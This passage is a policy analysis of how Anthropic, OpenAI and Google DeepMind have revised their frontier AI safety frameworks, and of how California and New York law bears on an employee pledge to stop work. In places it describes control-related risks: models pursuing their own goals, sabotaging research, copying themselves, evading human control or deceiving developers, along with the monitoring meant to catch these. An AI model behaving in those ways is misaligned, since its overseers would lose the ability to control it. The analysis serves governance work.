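The rewrite also removed other provisions a signer might have used in a pledge. It dropped the lower threshold for AI research, at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. Reaching it would have required the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 instead recommends that developers argue that their systems won't commit high-stakes sabotage.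 Anthropic expects to make this argument but doesn't guarantee that it will. The thresholds also no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons, and the policy doesn't mention cyberattacks, which the company had listed since 2024 as a risk to keep assessing. Anthropic didn't explain either omission.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky defends version 3.0 by pointing out that the policy was always open to revision. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, and Zvi Mowshowitz object that Anthropic's staff and the public had been led to treat the pause as unconditional. If they are right, people who joined the company partly because of the pause were relying on something its leaders regarded as provisional.

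The text of version 1.0 supports Karnofsky on Anthropic's right to revise the policy. Anthropic wrote on the first page that the framework would "evolve over time", and later that the procedure for testing and pausing "can and likely will be amended". It also said that the board would have to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

But the company also said it expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a level or adjusting a test. It could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In 2026, Anthropic loosened the restrictions because of ordinary competitors and a situation it said hadn't arisen yet.

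Anthropic also emphasized the pause to outsiders. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's approach, calls the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and describes the policy as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting".

Critics therefore seem to be right about what a reasonable person would have believed in 2023. Their case is weaker for someone who joined in 2025, because by then the footnote about competitors made the safeguards conditional. But Anthropic still described the policy on the first page of version 2.2 as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and put the exception in a footnote near the end of the main text. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the commitment had no such exception.

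Karnofsky also argued that hard thresholds created pressure to declare dangerous abilities absent. This would matter even if the critics were right about the promise. The pressure would have been worst at the higher levels. Anthropic had safeguards ready for ASL-3, so it could treat Opus 4 as dangerous without stopping any work. It had none ready for the next level, so honestly admitting that it couldn't rule out dangerous abilities could have halted its research for years. The evidence was also so ambiguous that people could have declared those abilities absent without lying.

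Anthropic's later conduct gives this argument some support. In November 2026, it declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. By then, meeting the threshold no longer automatically obliged it to stop, and it might have been slower to make the declaration under the old policy. But this is one case, and the company made the declaration in a filing for a share sale, where leaving out a material fact can have legal consequences.

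Critics could reply that if a company is under pressure to misjudge its own tests, outsiders should judge them instead. Version 3.0 partly does this by requiring outside review of some reports, but the reviewers can't stop anything.

Karnofsky thinks that version 3.0's Risk Reports do more good than the hard thresholds did. Anthropic based them on a May 2025 report about its safeguards, which it had found useful internally and for explaining risks to the public. Signers would learn more from the Risk Reports than they would have under version 2.2, but would have fewer grounds for demanding that Anthropic act on what they learned.

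Anthropic's assessment of its old policy partly supports hard requirements. Anthropic says they pushed it to build better filters against misuse, because it couldn't launch certain models without those filters. It hopes the published goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap will have the same effect. By 2 April 2026, it had met two of these goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Starting projects and writing a report are easier than meeting a security standard, so meeting these two goals is a weak test of whether published goals can push Anthropic as hard requirements did.

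In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, analysts at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports but note that both depend heavily on the company reporting honestly on itself. They also fear that other developers will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. That is plausible, since by Anthropic's account OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of version 1.0. Still, GovAI would rather have a company be honest about what it will do than retain a commitment it won't follow.

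An employee pledge might have changed that choice. The analysts were comparing an honest policy with an empty promise, but the promise might not have been empty if enough employees had been ready to stop work to enforce the pause. A pledge might also have worsened the pressure that Karnofsky describes.

### Reactions inside Anthropic

Little is publicly known about what Anthropic's staff thought of version 3.0. The employees with the clearest public positions, Karnofsky and chief scientist Jared Kaplan, both defended it. No employee appears to have said publicly that they resigned over it, and open objections from current staff are hard to find.

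The employees' silence is weak evidence that most of them agreed. Some may have objected internally, and many probably own shares in the company. Contracts are less likely to explain the silence, because Anthropic has promised since version 2.0 of the policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns. An employee who objected in February had no pledge to join and would have had to act alone, with no way of knowing how many colleagues felt the same.

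In February 2026, Anthropic gave employees an updated policy for reporting violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and it published the update in March. The update added reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation before they make an accusation. But the process is for breaches of the RSP, so it wouldn't help an employee who objects that the RSP itself has become weaker.

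### Amendments since February 2026

Anthropic has amended version 3 four times. The table leaves out minor edits and some changes to the scope and timing of reports.

| Version and date | Before | After | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | AI research threshold: a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | AI progress as a whole has to double in speed, not just researchers' productivity | Readers could take the old wording either way | Clarified, but in favour of the reading that is harder to meet |
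| 3.1, 2 April | "Separate internal reviewers" comment on Risk Reports | Anthropic will "solicit comprehensive internal feedback" | To clarify how it uses feedback | Slightly loosened |
| 3.2, 29 April | Anthropic consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust about outside reviewers | The Trust must approve the reviewers and can request a review | None given | Tightened |
| 3.3, 26 May | Novel weapons threshold: a model that can "significantly help threat actors" | A model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" they lack | To track the danger better | Mixed |
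| 3.4, 8 July | All regular-clearance staff see unredacted Risk Reports | "At least 200" employees do, and the rest see a lightly redacted version | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company | Loosened |
| 3.4, 8 July | No duty to disclose that a public report has redactions | Anthropic must disclose each one | Its last report already did so | Tightened |

Some revisions are hard to grade, such as Anthropic's May change to its weapons threshold, because a model could meet either the old or the new definition without meeting the other. The model now has to replace a world-leading specialist throughout the design and spread of a weapon, which is more than giving significant help. But the weapon only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, while the February text required damage "far beyond" it.

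The July revision of the AI research threshold is the most important of these changes for a pledge. Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it sees or expects AI progress at double the normal speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

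Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

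Anthropic said it would not count the threshold as met if AI was dramatically speeding up research but other factors were slowing progress by as much, because progress might then continue at the same rate. In that case, the threshold would be met only once the models could replace the whole research staff. Excluding this case makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration. But an employee who worries that people are losing their understanding of how the models are made might want the threshold to apply anyway, since AI would be doing much of the research even if the overall pace hadn't changed.

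## How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks have changed

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework once, in April 2025, and announced a second revision in August 2026. Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework three times since May 2024. Like Anthropic, both labs loosened clauses that a signer might have relied on, but they also added new duties.

### The end of OpenAI's medium-risk rule

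OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a plan to rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each area would get two ratings, one without safety measures and one with them. OpenAI could release a model only if the rating with safety measures was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

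This rule would have given a pledge a short trigger: *OpenAI releases a model that it rates above Medium after mitigation.* In its 7 February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still described the rule as current and mentioned that a revised framework would follow that year. OpenAI dropped the rule about two months later.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI explained in the change log that it removed Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This is a strange reason, since OpenAI could previously release a model only if it was rated Medium or lower. OpenAI did not mention in the log that it had also dropped this rule.

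The change was smaller in practice than it looks, because under both versions OpenAI could release a model with High abilities if its safeguards were good enough. Goldman and Kahn, however, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models after previously ruling out anything above medium. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the new text "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but concluded that it made no functional difference.

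OpenAI changed how it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the 2023 version, it would rerun its tests with the safeguards switched on. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would usually do badly on those tests, even if a determined user could get past the refusals. In version 2, OpenAI called this approach flawed and promised to assess each safeguard separately. That is probably a better way to find out whether a model is safe, but it is worse for a pledge. Signers could previously have checked a rating, but now they have to judge whether OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimized a risk.

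### Persuasion

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. In 2023, it had defined High as matching the persuasive power of "a country-wide change agent", and Critical as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, recent models had already reached Medium when OpenAI dropped the category. Under the old rule, OpenAI could not have released a model rated High until safeguards brought its rating back down.

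OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that the harm be immediate or irreversible. It concluded that persuasion didn't qualify, and now addresses it through usage policies and monitoring of released products. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks. A safety researcher at another organisation told Goldman and Kahn that the change seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

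Mowshowitz objected that people can't easily undo the effects of a very persuasive model, because the model could persuade them not to try. This seems right for models near the old Critical level. OpenAI's reasoning works better for ordinary propaganda, which monitoring can catch while a campaign is still running. But OpenAI removed the whole scale, including the Critical level, where its reasoning is weakest.

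OpenAI has since addressed persuasion again in a separate framework, announced on 28 May to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks it covers, but describes the company's approach as exploratory and sets no threshold for it, so employees who worry about manipulation still can't hold OpenAI to one.

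### The arrival of the marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework made no exception for competitors' actions. Version 2 added one in section 4.3, which lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. The change log describes this as a step to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", although the earlier version had no such clause. OpenAI was more open in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the clause among the main changes and sets out its conditions.

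Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on threats from advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Zach Stein-Perlman, whose review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is mostly critical, welcomed the clause. He doubted that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival, but thought a promise to announce the change was better than nothing. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. Both views can be right, because a company that may lower its safeguards openly has less reason to do it in secret, but employees who had relied on the 2023 text lost an unconditional rule.

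### Changes missing from the change log

Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's change log because it was incomplete. A comparison of the two texts supports this. The log's twelve entries omit the following changes.

| December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests versions of the model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning appears only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Loosened |
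| Qualified independent auditors check the test results and safeguards | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it | Loosened |
| OpenAI tests again whenever effective compute more than doubles | No fixed interval between tests | Loosened |
| The Preparedness team reports every month to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board | No regular report | Loosened |
| Critical for AI research: the model can do such research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the computing power needed | Critical: the model is a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months | Loosened |
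| Critical for hacking: the model can exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Critical: it can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tightened |

Of the dropped provisions, the one on fine-tuning drew a public complaint. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrow set of examples, such as laboratory protocols or hacking exercises. This can bring out abilities that the ordinary version doesn't show, so a lab that skips it may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

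In version 2, OpenAI replaced the provision with tests of a model variant that almost never refuses, run at its strongest settings and with the best available tools for getting performance out of it. This addresses the problem that refusals could hide what the model can do, but the tests don't measure how much capability an attacker could add with special training.

According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI ignored its promises to test fine-tuned versions and have independent audits while those promises were in force. If so, employees who had signed a pledge with a breach trigger in 2024 would have had grounds to act, and OpenAI removed those grounds by changing its framework. Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale when it relaxed or reworded three of the four requirements of its first policy that it had missed.

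The last row of the table shows that an unannounced change can also make a threshold easier to reach. Mowshowitz thought the hacking thresholds were essentially unchanged, but the 2023 wording covered all software, and nobody could demonstrate that a model can break into all software. Under that wording, OpenAI would have had more room to argue in September 2026 that Astra wasn't Critical. It would still have had to address a second test, on new kinds of attack, which is almost the same in both versions.

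### What version 2 improved

The most important gain was protection against a misaligned model inside the company. The 2023 version's only sentence on the subject required "dependable evidence" that a model with Critical abilities wouldn't start Critical-level tasks on its own, but didn't explain how to establish this. Version 2 requires safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, and describes several ways to comply. In February 2026, critics of GPT-5.3-Codex based most of their accusations against OpenAI on this requirement.

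Version 2 also applies to AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. For models above the High threshold, OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards.

OpenAI's biology threshold improved in one way and got weaker in another. In 2023, OpenAI asked whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" without fixing a date for the comparison. As other chatbots got better, a new model's extra help would have looked smaller, so a dangerous model could have stayed below the threshold. In version 2, OpenAI compares each model with the tools available in 2021, which fixes this problem. But under the 2023 version, a model also rated High if it enabled an expert to develop any new biological or chemical threat. In version 2, help for experts counts only at the Critical level, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous.

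In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI moved three dangers to a list of "research categories", which it studies but hasn't set thresholds for: help with nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Under the 2023 version, that last ability was enough for a Critical rating, and OpenAI could have continued developing the model only after safeguards lowered the rating. If a model showed the ability now, the response listed in version 2 is to make it a tracked category.

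### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It planned to bring its monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment, and to involve outside organisations. It did not give a date or publish a draft.

Some of the rules OpenAI announced that day would make good clauses. For example, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models of a certain capability use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Signers could check compliance with this rule much more easily than with one that depends on the word "sufficiently". But until OpenAI puts the rule in its framework,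 it can drop the rule without amending anything.

Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards under the existing framework, and its post linked to the April 2025 version. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices, and it appears not to have released a successor to version 2 by early December.

It is hard to predict whether the new version will be stricter. The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit give OpenAI good reasons to tighten it, and the company already uses a lot of computing power for monitoring. But OpenAI has also learned how expensive it is to hold back a large training run, and softening the halt clause would be the obvious way to avoid having to do that again.

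The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Under the 2023 version of the framework, this team ran the tests, wrote the monthly reports and proposed changes to the framework. Version 2 assigns it none of these duties, so OpenAI probably didn't break its framework even if it did disband the team.

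### How OpenAI amends its framework

Under version 2, OpenAI amends the framework the same way it makes decisions about models. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or their appointee decides. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year but doesn't promise to publish the result, so outsiders can't tell whether it carried out the review due in April 2026.

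The written process was a little more demanding in 2023. Any team could propose a change, but its proposal had to include the evidence for and against the change. Version 2 doesn't mention this requirement.

OpenAI doesn't have to warn staff or the public before it changes the Preparedness Framework, or explain a change afterwards. In its legal framework, by contrast, OpenAI promises to publish a log of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. That promise covers only the legal framework, and the company says it will continue to use the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The clauses most useful to signers are therefore in the document that OpenAI can change with less explanation.

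OpenAI doesn't promise to keep old versions online either. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has its own copy of OpenAI's 2023 text, so access to at least that version doesn't depend on the company's website.

### Google DeepMind's three revisions

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its framework in May 2024 and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. By then it had published version 2.0, so the first version was more of a plan than a set of rules in force.

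| Version | Capability thresholds | Security for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research | A scale of levels, not yet matched to particular thresholds |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Drops autonomy; replaces two biology thresholds with one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; adds levels for models that might evade human control | Recommends RAND level 2 for misuse, and levels 3 and 4 for AI research |
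| 3.0, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation; merges two cyberattack thresholds; rewords the AI research threshold | Recommended levels stay the same |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Adds Tracked Capability Levels, for weapons and for stealth and situational awareness | Raises misuse from level 2 to level 2+ |

Version 1.0 of Google's framework came closest to a halt clause. If a model set off an early warning before the right protections were ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching the threshold unprotected. Under version 2.0, Google's response plan *may* include a pause. Google also replaced its aim of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning with a promise of regular tests.

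In Version 2.0, Google also wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, arguing that some protections do society little good unless every leading developer adopts them. This argument makes some sense for protections against theft, since a thief who can't steal Google's model may steal an equally dangerous one from a less careful lab. It makes much less sense for protections against a model that might sabotage research inside Google, because another lab's carelessness doesn't make that model any safer.

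Google's condition is also looser than OpenAI's, because Google did not commit to announcing a change or to staying more protective than its rivals. An employee who signed the pledge could have learned that Google was relying on the condition only by noticing that a protection was missing.

In version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached the first AI research threshold if it could significantly speed up research, for example by tripling the pace of improvement in algorithms. Version 2.0 covered a model that could speed up AI progress as a whole, for example by doubling its pace, or had already done so. In version 3.0, the model must already have sped up progress substantially, and Google gives no figure. A lab can identify past acceleration more reliably than it can predict future acceleration, but the dangerous period has already begun by the time a model meets this test.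 Signers would also have trouble agreeing on what "substantially" means.

Version 3.0 was stricter in other respects. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. Google added manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, which suggests that a lab can write a threshold for this danger if it wants to, though testing for it may still be difficult. Google also extended its safety case reviews, previously required only for external launches, to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities.

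Version 3.1 tightened the framework by raising the recommended security for misuse risks, but it may also have moved one danger to a lower category. Google now lists stealth and situational awareness as a Tracked level, the category it uses for less extreme harm, whereas version 2.0 listed a nearly identical level as Critical. The duties attached to the new level are more definite than Google's earlier exploratory approach, so the lower label matters less than it seems to.

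**Amending the framework.** Google doesn't appear to have said publicly who may change the framework. Flynn and colleagues write only that it will evolve with new research, stakeholder input and experience. Google published and announced version 3.0 on the same day, and announced version 3.1 in a few sentences added to the post from the previous September. Those sentences describe the new Tracked levels but not the higher security recommendation, so signers who read only the announcement would have missed a change in their favour. Google has published its versions as separate documents, but doesn't appear to promise that the old ones will stay online.

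### Ways of loosening a framework

| Way of loosening | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Redefining a threshold | Critical for AI research now requires a superhuman researcher or a fivefold speed-up | The AI research threshold now requires acceleration that has already happened |
| Adding an escape clause tied to competitors | Section 4.3, April 2025 | Statement on other labs' protocols, February 2025 |
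| Narrowing the scope | Persuasion dropped; nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy and self-copying moved to research categories | Autonomy dropped in version 2.0 |
| Changing the text close to a release | Version 2, the day before the release of o3 | No clear case |

Thresholds for AI research seem especially unstable, since Anthropic has also rewritten its own more than once. This may be because nobody has much experience measuring how far AI speeds up research. These are also the thresholds a lab would lose the most by obeying, and signers can't tell from the wording alone which reason mattered more.

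Anthropic probably added its footnote about competitors in October 2024, and Google and OpenAI added similar escape clauses within the next six months. The labs may have copied one another, or each may have noticed separately that it had promised to stop while its rivals carried on. Because all three have such a clause, a pledge that covers them can't avoid the problem by relying on a lab without one.

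Google's framework covers more dangers now than it did in February 2025. OpenAI added research categories to its framework but removed persuasion. Signers who care about a particular danger will learn more by checking whether the framework still covers it than by counting categories.

The timing pattern has only one clear instance. OpenAI published version 2 just before it released o3, but wrote in it that even its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. OpenAI therefore probably didn't need the looser text to release o3. Both labs also release models so often that almost any revision will fall close to a release. Anthropic narrowed a requirement in its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. This is better evidence that a deadline can shape a revision, because the requirement was about to apply to that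 model.

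## Choosing the document and the version to name

A pledge that refers only to "Anthropic's safety framework" could mean either of two documents, one of which has had nine versions. OpenAI also has two documents that could be called its safety framework. Each lab wrote one of its two documents to comply with new laws, so a drafter needs to know what those laws require before choosing.

### What the laws require

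The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control.

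The company has to describe its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. But the legislature didn't set any thresholds or safeguards, so a company can write undemanding ones and still comply. This may be why the bill passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice.

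A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, but nobody has to approve the justification. Signers could learn of a change up to a month after the company made it. Anthropic's voluntary policy is better in this respect, because Anthropic promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

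A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Gallagher argues that the penalty does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If several hundred researchers stopped work for three months, it would probably cost the company much more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and follow them. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.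 Unlike California's law, the act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might one day use that power to say more about what a framework must contain.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*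 (2025). The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but a company that departs from its framework hasn't necessarily broken the Act.

No federal law appears to have displaced the state laws by early December 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress could, and a House draft from June would do so (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block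 unsafe models*, 2026). A pledge should therefore not depend on Senate Bill 53 still being in force. If its trigger names the lab's document instead of saying that the lab "violates California law", the trigger would survive even if Congress overrides the state law.

### What the laws add to a pledge

If a pledge names the framework the lab uses to comply with California's law, a breach of that framework is also unlawful. Signers can then tell colleagues and the public that they are refusing to help the company break the law, which many people will find easier to accept than a dispute about company policy. The law also gives signers a dated record of every material change to the framework, with the company's reasons.

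A less obvious benefit is that a large developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it probably also covers the lab's answers to signers' written questions, which the redrafted breach trigger relies on. A lab could still decline to answer.

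The law's whistleblower protection is narrower than many employees may expect. The California Legislature limited the new provisions to an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or property damage, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The protection probably covers someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but not an engineer who makes training runs faster.

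A covered employee may take information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk;
- the lab has violated the law, which includes failing to follow the framework it published to comply.

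An employee who reports a breach of a purely voluntary policy would usually have to show that the breach created a danger. That is harder than showing the breach itself, because a lab can break a safety rule without anyone being in danger yet.

The list of permitted recipients does not include journalists, most co-signers, or a referee chosen by the signers. A safety tester who sent confidential results to the referee could therefore not rely on these provisions. It would be safer for the tester to report through the permitted channels, and for the pledge to rely on what the lab states in public or in reply to the signers. Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

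If a lab punishes a covered employee who made a protected disclosure, the employee need only show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which Senate Bill 53 leaves in place.

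However, the new provisions protect disclosures, not work stoppages. Even if a court temporarily protects a whistleblower while a case is pending, the lab may still discipline that person for unrelated conduct, and it would presumably argue that a walkout was unrelated. The general law also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would violate a statute, so it might protect an engineer who refused to switch off a safeguard that the lab's legal framework required. But it probably doesn't cover a pledge that asks people who had no part in the breach to stop all capabilities work for months. Signers should get legal advice before relying on any of these protections.

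### Labs with two documents

Shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said would serve for that law and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic says the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. The voluntary policy has left out some of these dangers since February 2026. But if Gallagher is right that the company attached no binding safeguards to its risk tiers, signers who worry about cyberattacks would find no duty in the framework that they could hold the company to, even though it covers the subject.

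OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) has the same role. OpenAI writes in it that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under California's law. When it published the FGF in May 2026, OpenAI added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking California's law over GPT-5.3-Codex three months before the FGF came out, so anyone making a similar complaint now would probably have to start from the FGF.

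The two OpenAI documents describe similar dangers, and the legal framework's top tier for hacking is nearly word for word the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. But only the Preparedness Framework includes an instruction to halt development at that level. In the legal framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable until it has reduced that risk. The legal framework's risk processes apply to models OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. OpenAI could therefore ignore the halt clause, which is the best clause for a pledge in any of the three main frameworks, and still comply with the document it has named for legal purposes.

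Signers seem to have only a weak argument that OpenAI indirectly brought the halt clause into the legal document. OpenAI does write that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. But that appendix concerns governance, and OpenAI has designated only one document as its framework under the law.

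OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU's code. Outsiders can't read the full framework, and a pledge that named it would bind signers to a document most of them had never seen.

If a pledge named only the legal document, signers would have the benefits of the law but very little to enforce. Naming only the voluntary policy would give them the stronger clauses without most of the legal support. Some support would remain because California also bans materially false statements about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk", whether or not they concern the legal framework. The Attorney General might therefore be able to sue a lab that falsely announced it was following its voluntary policy.

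The pledge should probably name both documents. It can take its trigger from the voluntary policy and treat a breach of the legal document as a separate ground for stopping work. The drafter should add that complying with one document does not excuse breaking the other. Otherwise OpenAI could answer a complaint about the halt clause by pointing out, correctly, that it had followed its Frontier Governance Framework.

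A pledge that names both documents also needs its own definitions, since the labs use similar words for different things. In OpenAI's legal framework, "severe harm" includes an incident with just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, far below the level in its Preparedness Framework. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves the statutory meaning to its compliance documents. If a pledge doesn't define "catastrophic risk", one signer could take it to mean human extinction and another an accident that kills just over 50 people.

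### Fixed and moving references

Lawyers call it *incorporation by reference* when one text makes another document part of itself by naming it. A pledge can do this with a *static*, or fixed, reference to the document as it stood on one date, in which case later amendments don't count. It can also use a *dynamic*, or moving, reference, which includes later amendments. Contracts often signal a dynamic reference with the words "as amended from time to time".

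US federal agencies must name a specific edition when they adopt an outside publication, such as an engineering standard, in their regulations. They need new government approval before they can adopt a later edition. This keeps a private organisation from changing the law by revising its own publication. Employees who tie a pledge to their lab's safety framework have the same problem, because the lab could change what they pledged by revising the framework. Unlike in the federal case, the organisation making the revisions is also the one the framework is meant to restrain.

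California's law contains a moving reference of this kind. A developer must comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which presumably means the one in force at the time. A lab that finds a requirement inconvenient can therefore change it, publish a justification and comply with the new text. Employees who copy the law's approach into a pledge will give the lab the same freedom.

Some drafters would want a third option, in which the pledge refers to either the version in force when people signed or the current version, whichever is stricter.

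### A pledge signed on 1 January 2025

Suppose Anthropic employees had signed this pledge on 1 January 2025: *We will stop capabilities work for three months if Anthropic trains models without the security its Responsible Scaling Policy requires.* Version 2.0 of the policy was in force that day.

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic discovers a flaw on 20 February 2026 that would let an ordinary criminal group steal the weights of a model that needs ASL-3 security. The repair will take six weeks, and no interim measure would give the same protection. Anthropic keeps training a more capable successor. Version 3.0 takes effect on 24 February, and the signers meet the next day to decide whether they have to stop work.

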